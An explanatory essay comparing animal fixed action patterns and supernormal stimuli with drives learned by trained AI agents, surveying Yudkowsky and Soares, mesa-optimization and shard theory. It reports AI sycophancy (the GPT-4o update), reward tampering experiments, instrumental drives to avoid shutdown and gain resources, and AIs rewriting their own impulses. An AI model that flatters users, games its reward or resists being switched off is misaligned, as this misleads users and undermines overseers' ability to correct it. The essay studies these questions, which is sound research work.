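# What animal fixed action patterns and supernormal stimuli suggest about learned AI drives

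## Animal routines, exaggerated stimuli and trained agents

In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, came to see much of what birds and fish do as stereotyped routines that a few simple features of the surroundings can trigger. Ethologists also found that an artificial object with those features exaggerated sometimes draws a stronger response than the natural one. Training a neural network to act is somewhat like natural selection, in that it keeps behaviour that scores well. Some people who try to predict what these networks will pursue have looked to animals for guidance.

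### How a goose retrieves an egg

Greylag geese nest on the ground, where an egg can roll out of the nest. In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), Lorenz and Tinbergen analyzed the movement the goose uses to retrieve it. (A taxis is an orienting movement that a stimulus steers from moment to moment.) Psych Web's online textbook page *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz* describes the whole sequence. The goose sees the egg, looks away and looks back. She makes several short head movements towards it, then stretches her neck fully and waddles forward, low to the ground. Once the underside of her bill touches the egg, she slowly contracts her neck and rolls the egg towards the nest, moving her bill from side to side to keep it on course. If the egg gets away from her, she returns to the nest, notices the egg still lying outside and starts again.

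Lorenz and Tinbergen suspected that one mechanism pulled the egg toward the nest and another steered it, and they tried to separate the two. Lorenz described the tests forty years later in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung* (1978). After the goose had begun to pull, an experimenter snatched the egg from under its bill. The goose kept drawing its neck back until its bill reached the nest, where it gave the eggs already there a feeble roll. But the steering stopped, and film of these empty pulls showed no side-to-side movement.

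Two further tests showed that the feel of the egg slipping sideways sets off each steering correction. When the experimenters gave the goose a small cube, which lies steady on the bill, she pulled it in without any balancing movements, just as she did with no object. When they laid a bundle of reeds at a slant so that it forced the egg off course, she followed the egg with her bill and tried to get past it to correct its path. The pull, by contrast, needs a stimulus only to start it.

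Retellings often omit this distinction. A tutorial from the textbook publisher Macmillan describes the goose as continuing her side-to-side movement all the way back to the nest even after the egg has gone, but the film showed the opposite. The error matters for any comparison with machines because it makes a behaviour with one rigid part and one responsive part seem wholly rigid.

According to Lorenz, the pull is fixed in force as well as form. An object that is too light rises into the air, and one slightly heavier than an egg stays where it is, even though the goose's neck is strong enough to drag a tablecloth off a table with a full teapot on it. If the object is too big, the movement jams, and the goose cannot walk backwards with it instead. Lorenz compared the two mechanisms to a ship whose navigator can steer it and order full or half speed, but cannot change how the parts of the engine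 move together. He gave no count of birds or trials, and a description of this sort cannot support his claim that the pull does not vary at all.

### Fixed action patterns, sign stimuli and supernormal stimuli

The neck pull is the standard example of a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped, species-typical sequence of behaviour that tends to run to completion once triggered. Lorenz took such patterns to be inherited. The biographical encyclopedia entry *Lorenz, Konrad Zacharias* lists the signs he looked for in 1932. One was that an animal reared away from its own kind still performs the behaviour. Another was that an animal performs it where it can do no good, as the goose does with nothing under her bill. Longer sequences may have several steps, as in a digger wasp's hunt for bees, where Tinbergen found a separate cue for each step.

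Interest in fixed action patterns in vertebrates faded after the early 1960s. Ronacher (2019), in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns*, thinks this was probably because inherited components were hard to tell from learned ones. The concept fared better in research on crickets and grasshoppers, whose songs come from hard-wired circuits that physiologists could trace neuron by neuron. Some biologists now use the term "modal action pattern", which *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* explains as a similar sequence with room for individual variation.

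The sight of an egg outside the nest triggers the goose's routine, but many birds respond to objects that only roughly resemble eggs. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reports that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate all sorts of objects as long as they are rounded, and that size and colour hardly matter. Roundness is then the sign stimulus, the simple feature that sets off a fixed action pattern.

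Ethologists look for such features with dummy experiments, in which they show animals models that differ in one feature at a time. Tinbergen tested the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose male grows a red belly in spring and defends a territory, by placing models in more than 20 occupied territories. Crude models with a red underside drew much fiercer attacks than models without red, even lifelike ones. Red on the back worked far less well than red on the belly, so the position of the red mattered as well as the colour.

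An animal that ignores a feature in one of these tests may still be able to perceive it. Male grayling butterflies chase paper females of any colour, and Tinbergen long thought the species was colour-blind. But the same males strongly prefer yellow and blue when they are looking for flowers to feed on. A sign stimulus therefore belongs to one reaction, and a different reaction in the same animal can depend on different features. Tinbergen reserved the word "releaser" for structures and movements that evolved to send sign stimuli to members of the same species, such as the stickleback's belly. Later writers often use it for any sign stimulus.

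Tinbergen found that most of these reactions grow stronger as the situation contains more of the relevant features, or more intense ones. An artificial or exaggerated stimulus can therefore draw a stronger response than the natural one, and is then called a supernormal stimulus. In Psych Web's example, a bird struggles to retrieve a model egg the size of a football and neglects the normal egg beside it.

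### How training produces an agent

A trained agent is a neural network that chooses actions. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Some trained agents only run mazes, while others are language models that write and test software.

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) and receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the penalty from 2.3 to 1.6. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After very many such steps, the network can continue most kinds of text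 that people write, including text in which people pursue aims and argue for them.

Reinforcement learning comes next. It is training that makes actions more likely when they are followed by a high score, the reward. The network attempts a task, such as getting out of a maze or fixing a program, and something scores the attempt. The scorer may be a simple check, for instance whether the program passes its tests. It may also be a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict human approval. In the simplest version of the method, the weights then change by

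Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that a network with those weights takes action a in situation s. The term with ∇ gives the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. R is the reward for this attempt, b is the average reward, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. An action that led to a better result than usual becomes more likely, and one that led to a worse result becomes less likely. (This is gradient descent again, with the reward, its sign reversed, in place of the prediction penalty.)

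Suppose an agent at a fork in a maze is equally likely to turn left or right. A single number z, which starts at 0, controls the choice, and the probability of turning left is 1/(1 + e^−z). The agent turns left, gets out and receives a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.5. With α set to 1, z rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that the agent turns left on its next attempt rises from 50 to about 56 per cent.

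Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. The formula doesn't describe what the designers wanted, and the network doesn't need to represent reward for the update to work. The update changes the weights that affected the action's probability, so gradient descent strengthens whatever computation preceded the high reward. At the fork, that computation could have been a plan for reaching the exit or just a habit of turning left.

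The method also assigns credit crudely. A language model may take thousands of steps before it receives one score, and the simplest methods apply that score to every step. A successful attempt therefore reinforces any pointless detours along with the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, the effects of these detours tend to cancel out, because the detours occur about as often in failures as in successes. Training still reinforces anything that reliably accompanies success, whether or not the designers intended it.

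### Why a proxy can score as well as the aim

A proxy is something that accompanied success during selection or training and that the agent pursues instead of success. Suppose a green lamp hangs over the exit in every training maze, and one network heads for exits while another heads for green lamps. Both take the same path through every maze and collect the same reward, so no one could tell them apart by their scores, however long they trained on these mazes.

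A few exceptions may not help much. Suppose the lamp hangs away from the exit in one maze out of a thousand, and the reward is 1 for getting out and 0 for failing. A network that follows the lamp then loses at most 0.001 on average, which is easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations of training. If green is easier to detect than an exit, the network will also probably learn the lamp rule first. That rule soon earns almost the full reward on almost every maze, so R − b is close to zero nearly all the time, and little remains to push the network toward the intended rule. The rule it ends up with depends on what is easy to learn and what it had already learned from text, as well as on the score.

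Similarly, a rounded object at the edge of a ground-nesting bird's nest is nearly always an egg, so a bird that responds to roundness should raise about as many young as one that recognizes eggs more precisely. The two birds would behave differently only when somebody puts another rounded object there. Many proxies are harmless because they never diverge from the aim in this way.

### Two meanings of "drive"

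For an ethologist, a drive is an inner push towards a kind of behaviour. Lorenz thought that an animal had many drives, each tied to its own behaviour. He thought a jackdaw, for example, had several social drives, and that other jackdaws supplied the stimuli that let it act on each. He noticed that animals strive for the chance to perform instinctive acts but not simple reflexes. Dogs, for example, are not known to look for things that make them blink. The search can be flexible even when the act that ends it is fixed. Lorenz took this distinction from the American psychologist Wallace Craig, who in 1918 had separated the "appetitive behaviour" that begins a cycle from the "consummatory act" that closes it. Lorenz also held that each drive builds up until the animal discharges it. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a review on the welfare of farm animals, recounts how biologists largely discarded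 this theory.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used "drive" in a different sense in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His drives are tendencies that follow from having almost any goal. An AI that plans how to win chess games has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win while it is off, and a reason to acquire more computing power, because that helps it play better. Neither tendency has to be trained into the AI, because both follow from the goal if the AI is good enough at working out what would serve it.

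The two kinds of drive differ when the behaviour stops being useful. Omohundro's chess player would switch itself off if that would somehow win the game, since it never valued staying on for its own sake. A drive in the ethologist's sense can persist when it achieves nothing, as when the goose completes her pull with no egg to retrieve. The comparison between animals and trained agents uses the ethologist's sense. A learned drive is a lasting tendency, acquired in training, to act towards some kind of outcome or in some kind of way.

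### The question and four answers

Tinbergen gave a reason for caution about applying these findings to trained agents. He held that only innate behaviour depends on sign stimuli, and that many, if not all, conditioned reactions depend on a quite different type of stimulus situation. A network usually starts from random weights, so in one sense all its behaviour is conditioned. In another sense, training does for the network what evolution did for the goose, because it builds the whole system rather than adding habits to an animal that already has instincts. Which description is better is part of the dispute.

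Researchers disagree about what drives training leaves in an agent and how closely they resemble those of animals. It is unclear whether these drives persist after their purpose has gone, as the goose's neck pull does, and whether an exaggerated cue can capture them. On one view, AIs acquire instinct-like drives towards whatever accompanied reward, and these drives will misfire in situations that training never contained. A more hopeful view treats learned drives as habits, which designers can shape by choosing what to reward and in which circumstances. Other researchers expect an agent trained on enough different tasks to replace its separate routines with one general goal, possibly reward itself. Still others reject the comparison because they think evolution and gradient descent are too different for animal behaviour to be a good guide to neural networks.

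## The view that AIs acquire instinct-like drives that misfire

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw the most pessimistic conclusion from the comparison with animals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training gives AIs drives nobody chose, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would pursue those drives and kill everyone as a side effect. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the essays they published online to accompany the book, presents their biological case most fully.

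### Squirrels and taste buds

Many ancestors of modern squirrels starved in winter. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the instinct became a compulsion. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts because it wanted descendants and had worked out that it must eat in January to mate in spring. That would take a brain with concepts of winter, eating and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. The urge to hoard came first because evolution could produce it much more easily.

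Yudkowsky and Soares add that in a handful of studies squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of their nuts, apparently mostly because they forgot where they were. They suggest that a squirrel that planned for winter might choose more memorable places. This is weak evidence, since a squirrel could bury nuts expecting to eat them and still forget where they are. But their argument requires only that hoarding without foresight be possible, which is easy to believe given the goose that goes through the motions of pulling in an egg that isn't there.

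Their other example is the human taste for sugar. To make people want nutrition itself, evolution would have needed genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and for a link between that knowledge and appetite. Making sweetness pleasant was far simpler. Sweet foods supplied scarce calories, so sweetness worked as a proxy for nutrition until people learned to make food much sweeter than anything their ancestors ate.

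The taste bud example matters more to the argument than the squirrel example. A squirrel in a strange place might bury nuts to no purpose, but harmlessly. People plan how to get what they like, and they have built whole industries around an appetite that now often damages their health. Their intelligence gave them new ways to satisfy the proxy but did not replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI's drive can likewise match what the developers want while the AI has few options, then diverge from it once the AI has many.

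Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, although critics point to large differences between the two. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score now, and a crude impulse is often easier to reach than an understanding of what the developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs already have squirrel-like impulses, and that a superintelligence would probably inherit a tangle of goals from an earlier stage full of such impulses.

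They also make an argument that doesn't depend on instincts. Even if training could produce only AIs that plan coherently, the training data would fit "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped" equally well, which is the same problem as in the example of the green lamp over the maze exit.

### The argument before language models

Yudkowsky was already using the food example in March 2007, in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*. He called a candy bar a superstimulus, another word for a supernormal stimulus, because it has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. Borrowing a term from machine learning, he described the candy bar as a point outside the "training dataset". He worried then that companies compete to make products more tempting even after the products begin to harm their customers.

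That November, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* stated the general principle, and Yudkowsky cited the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992) for it. An animal carries out the adaptations that helped its ancestors reproduce, rather than calculating what would leave the most descendants today. Yudkowsky compared taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Neither essay reports an experiment that varied the sugar in a food and measured the response, as Tinbergen did with the red on his model sticklebacks.

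The argument became a theory of neural networks in 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the score used in training. If the network plans perfectly, the relationship between them is

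θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The right-hand part describes a network with weights θ that picks the behaviour π_θ that best serves its own objective, O_mesa. The left-hand part describes training, which picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on O_base. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through behaviour, so the ambiguity in the maze can persist even when the rewards contain enough information to resolve it.

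Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the reward doesn't come from the press, but a network that values presses will still press the button as often as one that values the light.

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that a capable agent might keep its proxies because they reduce how much it has to calculate. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without working this out. They suggested that complex environments create more pressure towards proxies, because an agent without them would have more to calculate.

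This argument supports the persistence of proxies better than the squirrel example does, but it was a hypothesis that they didn't test on any network. It also concerns agents that search for good plans, whereas a squirrel that hoards by instinct may not search at all. They presented evolution as an "evocative analogy" that they didn't expect to survive close scrutiny.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence from real AIs is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI described the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

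OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

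The training had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without each change, so its account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-based reward contributed.

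OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

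Researchers have since worked out how such feedback can produce flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result: whether agreement rises or falls depends on its covariance with the learned reward, measured over the answers the model gave before this training. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the share of answers that endorse it, and let r be the reward. Then

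Cov(A, r) = p(1 − p) × (average r when A = 1 − average r when A = 0)

If half the answers endorse the user and these earn 0.2 more reward on average, the covariance between endorsement and reward is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Because it is positive, endorsement becomes more common as training begins. This happens even if the difference in reward is small and the network has no concept of approval.

### An impulse to flatter, or a pursuit of approval

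Yudkowsky and Soares make two different claims about what AIs have learned. They write that AIs seem to have acquired a basic impulse to flatter, like the squirrel's instinct, and a paragraph later that AIs are learning to do whatever makes people press thumbs-up. Something in the conversation would trigger an impulse to flatter whether or not anyone could reward the flattery. A model that pursued approval would flatter less when the user couldn't see its answer, and would criticize users who clearly enjoyed criticism. It might also find ways of winning approval that training had never rewarded.

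The GPT-4o episode can't show which account is right, because both predict more flattery when user feedback is given more weight. Restoring the old model replaced the whole network, so it didn't show whether further training could have removed the tendency. Some of the flattery may also have come from ChatGPT following its system prompt. According to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's online essays, the 25 April prompt told ChatGPT to try to match the user's "vibe", and the 28 April prompt told it to avoid sycophantic flattery.

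That essay collects press reports of people who lost touch with reality during long conversations in which chatbots praised their supposed discoveries. The same chatbots can explain why encouraging such beliefs is harmful. They also show no sign of a larger plan. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when ChatGPT has strong influence over a hedge fund manager, it doesn't get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. This fits an impulse better than a strategy. But journalists chose these cases because they were extreme, and a model could want approval in the current conversation without caring about any other.

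Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a more direct test in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a user's claim that a particular wrong answer was right. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would. The false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking the user's approval.

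It doesn't follow that the models have an impulse to please users. They followed the same false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, and they usually sided with that source when it contradicted the user. But the user had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give a user's unsupported statement too much weight as evidence, in which case much of what looks like flattery would be credulity.

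Their test covers only factual questions, but GPT-4o's worst behaviour was praise and encouragement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of users' work, which a model can do without changing its answer to any factual question.

Praise and false agreement also seem to work differently inside a network. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity on examples with and without each behaviour, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for that behaviour. Adding the false-agreement direction as the model answered made it agree with more false claims but hardly affected its praise. The praise direction increased praise, with little effect on false agreement. They found the same pattern in several open models, mostly with arithmetic and simple facts.

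This counts against a single, general flattery mechanism, though both behaviours could still be separate means to one goal. Together with the private-grader test, it makes a collection of narrow tendencies more likely than a single pursuit of approval, so the squirrel is the better comparison so far, at least for praise.

### Whether shallow drives would last

The weakest step in the argument is the one from today's models to a superintelligence. Even if today's models have an impulse to flatter, impulses of this kind would have to persist as the system became far more capable, and then determine how it used its new abilities.

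More capable models aren't automatically less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an early finding by Perez and colleagues that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Developers can reduce sycophancy, though. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in less than 6 per cent of targeted tests, down from 14.5 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares expected improvements like this, and expect other odd behaviour to appear because the underlying cause remains. Results from Shapira and colleagues give some support to that. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was also much less willing to accept a suggestion from a credible source (27 per cent against 98). Still, flattery can't test the theory if its persistence is taken to show that training instils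 bad drives and its disappearance to show only that developers have hidden one. The theory's supporters would need to say in advance which other behaviour should appear, and where.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to doubt that shallow routines last. In *The Road to Wanting* they argue that selection favours agents that can predict and plan, just as a driver with a street map can make more trips than one who has memorized the turns. The same pressure could gradually remove any impulse that lowers the score. The human taste for sugar survived the growth of intelligence, but it was useful for nearly all of that time. As Yudkowsky noted in 2007, overeating is too recent a problem for evolution to have changed our taste buds much.

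A drive that survives also does not necessarily dominate behavior. Most people like sugar, but few organize their lives around it. In his essay on superstimuli, Yudkowsky wrote that abstract thought gives people a limited ability to resist temptation.

A capable AI might delete its impulses. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with an instinct for curiosity could decide it had outgrown the instinct and replace it with explicit calculations of what is worth finding out. An AI could remove an impulse to flatter in the same way.

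*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that this prospect isn't reassuring, because an AI would remove whatever it regarded as a flaw, judging by the preferences it already had. If two strange drives conflicted, a third might decide between them. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects intelligence to make an AI kind. But the argument no longer supports the prediction that squirrel-like drives will govern a superintelligence, only the weaker one that it will be governed by something its makers didn't choose.

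Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, writing that the inheritance of shallow drives is "just one possible example". They expect any method of growing a superintelligence to run into complications, including some with no parallel in biology. Refuting the squirrel story therefore wouldn't refute their conclusion, but evidence about squirrels and taste buds can't give it much support either.

The conclusion depends instead on how many ways training can go wrong and whether developers would catch them. Five independent faults, each with a 30 per cent chance of escaping notice, would give an 83 per cent chance that at least one went unnoticed. If a single test would expose all five but had a 30 per cent chance of failing, that chance would fall to 30 per cent.

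## The view that training builds habits designers can shape

Developers would have a better chance of catching faults if they knew what training puts into an agent. *Shard Theory* (2022), a hopeful series of essays by Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, proposes that training builds habits, and that whoever chooses the rewards can largely choose the habits.

A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past reward and activated by certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a friendship shard.

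### What reward does to an agent

Turner's central claim is that "reward is not the optimization target". Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts a piece of trash in a bin. Each press triggers an update like the one at the fork in the maze. While the robot tidies, its network mostly processes trash, bins and the movements of its arm, so the update mostly strengthens those computations. Turner imagines that one result is a circuit that uses motor routine 642 to grab the trash whenever the trash detector is active near the centre of the visual field.

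That circuit looks a lot like a fixed action pattern with its sign stimulus, but a shard can be more complicated. Turner guesses that a person's liking for candy consists of a few thousand small rules. One might make a hungry person salivate when they hear the word "candy", while another might activate the brain's planning system to get some. The person would still like candy if a few of the rules were missing, which is why Turner thinks designers don't have to get every habit exactly right.

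When several shards are active, each makes some actions more likely and others less so. A simple way to write this is

P(a | s) = exp(B(a, s)) / Σ_a′ exp(B(a′, s)), where B(a, s) = Σ_i w_i(s) · b_i(a)

Here w_i(s) is how active shard i is in situation s, and b_i(a) is how strongly it favours action a. Suppose the robot can either pick up some trash, which one shard favours with a strength of 2, or drive to its charger, which another favours with a strength of 1. It picks up the trash 73 per cent of the time. If a low battery makes the charging shard four times as active, the chance of picking up the trash falls to 12 per cent. Turner later looked for such competing tendencies inside a network that ran mazes.

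If the robot works out that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would. Its training strengthened computations about trash, and pressing the button puts no trash away. Each press would also make further presses more likely, until the robot neglected the trash altogether. A robot that foresaw this would have a reason to leave the button alone, just as people can avoid cocaine although they know their brains would find it very rewarding. A robot that hit the button by accident early in training might well become addicted, so Turner advises keeping the button out of its reach until it can predict the effect of pressing it.

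Turner had in mind training methods that only adjust how likely each action is. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero searches for moves that it predicts will lead to a win, which is what its training rewarded. Turner agrees that the method might matter, and suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search.

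Language models also undermine one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that an agent early in training was no more likely to think about reward than about the colour of the walls, so there would be no such thoughts for an update to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about how to score well and then succeeds, the update can strengthen that thought. Training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen it far more often than it strengthens any one specialized habit.

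Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against one crude form of reward-seeking, but Turner acknowledges that a model could choose its answers to get a high score without touching the code that computes it.

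### Whether an agent would seek out a supernormal stimulus

A trash detector can probably be fooled, just as a model egg fools a bird. Some picture might activate it more strongly than any real trash does. A robot that tried to make its detector as active as possible would look for such pictures, and a better planner would find more extreme ones.

Turner thinks shards don't work like this. The trash shard influences which plans the robot chooses, but the robot isn't trying to maximize the shard's activity. It decides whether to stare at the picture using the shards it has now, which favour plans that end with trash in bins. A robot that can predict that the floor will stay dirty should therefore reject the plan, however strongly looking at the picture would activate the shard.

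He illustrates the point with a mother who can make her child care either about working hard or about her assessment of how hard the child is working. A child who cares about the assessment has a reason to look for ways to fool her, while a child who cares about the work has no reason to fool himself, since he would get less done.

The argument depends on foresight, which a bird struggling with a giant egg presumably lacks. It also assumes the robot evaluates the plan with something other than the detector the picture fools. If the robot imagines the picture in detail and runs the same detector on what it imagines, it may rate the plan highly.

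Foresight protects a robot only from stimuli it would have to look for. Someone else can still put one in front of it, as candy makers do with sugar. Knowing about a trigger can help. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this and isn't already there, his other values will keep him away.

### Learning within a lifetime

Yudkowsky and Soares use the examples of squirrels and taste buds to compare training to evolution. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that learning within one person's lifetime is a much better comparison. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Evolution changes genes, which build a brain with a reward system and a capacity to learn, and the person's experiences then form their values. Gradient descent changes the network's weights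 directly, without such an intermediate stage.

Pope estimated the size of the difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In the same time, evolution makes one small adjustment to the mix of genes in the population. When the brain dies, everything it learned disappears except what it passed on through culture. To copy this, developers would have to train a network for a billion steps, delete it, slightly adjust the training setup and start again.

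Pope therefore interprets the taste for sugar differently from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky treats modern food as a new input to a system that evolution finished training long ago. Pope treats growing up with ice cream as a separate training run, because eating it rewards people and they learn to want it. He also argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that evolution couldn't penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers who see an AI misbehave can penalize it and add training examples of the situation in which it went wrong.

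On this account, the fault still exists, but it lies in the reward. A child learns to want ice cream because the brain's reward system responds to sugar whether or not the child needs it, and a designer's reward can be wrong in the same way. Designers can correct such mistakes faster than evolution can, because they can change the reward between training runs.

Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people care about genetic fitness itself. Early humans lacked the concept, so they could not vary in how much they cared about it, and selection requires variation. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before anyone rewards it for anything.

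When Pope wrote the first of these essays, he gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in predicting what AIs will value, evolution about 4 per cent and everything else the rest. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning. His own examples show that human learning is a mixed precedent. He says most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. Reward formed their values, but those values can now override it. Designers would want such stability only in good habits.

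In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist compares AI training to dog breeding and also argues that designers can supervise it closely. Evolution selected only for the spread of genes, the optimist says, which left open what kind of creature would spread them, while developers can specify billions of inputs and the outputs they expect. This describes learning to predict text fairly well, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because one score may cover thousands of steps.

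### Which concepts genes can specify

Turner has another reason to think that complex values come from learning. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he considers how genes could make people afraid of death. The genes would have to specify a circuit that activates when a person thinks about death. But the cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably learns its concepts more or less from scratch, so the concept of death won't form in a predictable place, and genes can't specify in advance where to attach the fear. AI designers have the same difficulty, because before training they can't write a program that will find a network's concept of a tree.

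The senses are different, because the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places. Genes could specify a circuit that responds to the look of a cute face and triggers reward. Such a circuit would detect a sign stimulus, and in Turner's view learning has to build more complicated values on simple foundations like this one.

Critics replied that crude cues may be enough to pick out a learned concept. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving object that stays nearby, which is nearly always its mother. While following her, it learns to recognize her, and the learned concept gradually takes over from the crude detector. If the object is a person or a glider instead, the chick can become attached to that. Another suggestion is that genes could encode something like ten rough pictures of trees, and connect a reaction to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly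 once the brain has developed.

A critical reviewer of Turner's essay makes a related point about fear. Just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates old circuits that control the body's fear response. The reviewer explains that newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting what these circuits will do, which ties the two together from the start. Turner replied that he knew of no evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts this way.

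He put the chance that genes pick out several interesting mental events at 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3, partly because of a blog comment about Daniel Lehrman, who criticized Lorenz's theory of instinct in the 1950s. Lorenz thought chicks were born with a tendency to peck. Lehrman pointed to research that traced pecking back to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and argued that the word "innate" discourages people from looking for such origins. His argument is a good reason to study how pecking develops, but it has little bearing on whether genes can attach a reaction to a learned concept. The way a chick comes to know its mother suggests that genes sometimes can, provided the chick's early surroundings are normal.

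*The heritability of human values* (2022) uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people, to argue against shard theory. But Turner could be right even if values are heritable, because genes could influence what people value by making some rewards stronger than others, without specifying any concept.

Unlike a genome, designers can wait until a network has learned a concept and then reward behaviour that depends on it. They can also search for the concept inside the finished network, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for praise and false agreement.

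### Rewarding good behaviour at OpenAI

If reward builds habits, an AI rewarded for honesty in some situations should become more honest in those situations. What will happen elsewhere is less obvious. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests how far such training spreads and how well it lasts.

They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model then wrote conversations that each called for one of these traits in one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering, along with criteria for scoring the answers. In one conversation, the user can't find a medical trial that the chatbot cited earlier and asks whether it is real. A good answer withdraws the claim without inventing new references.

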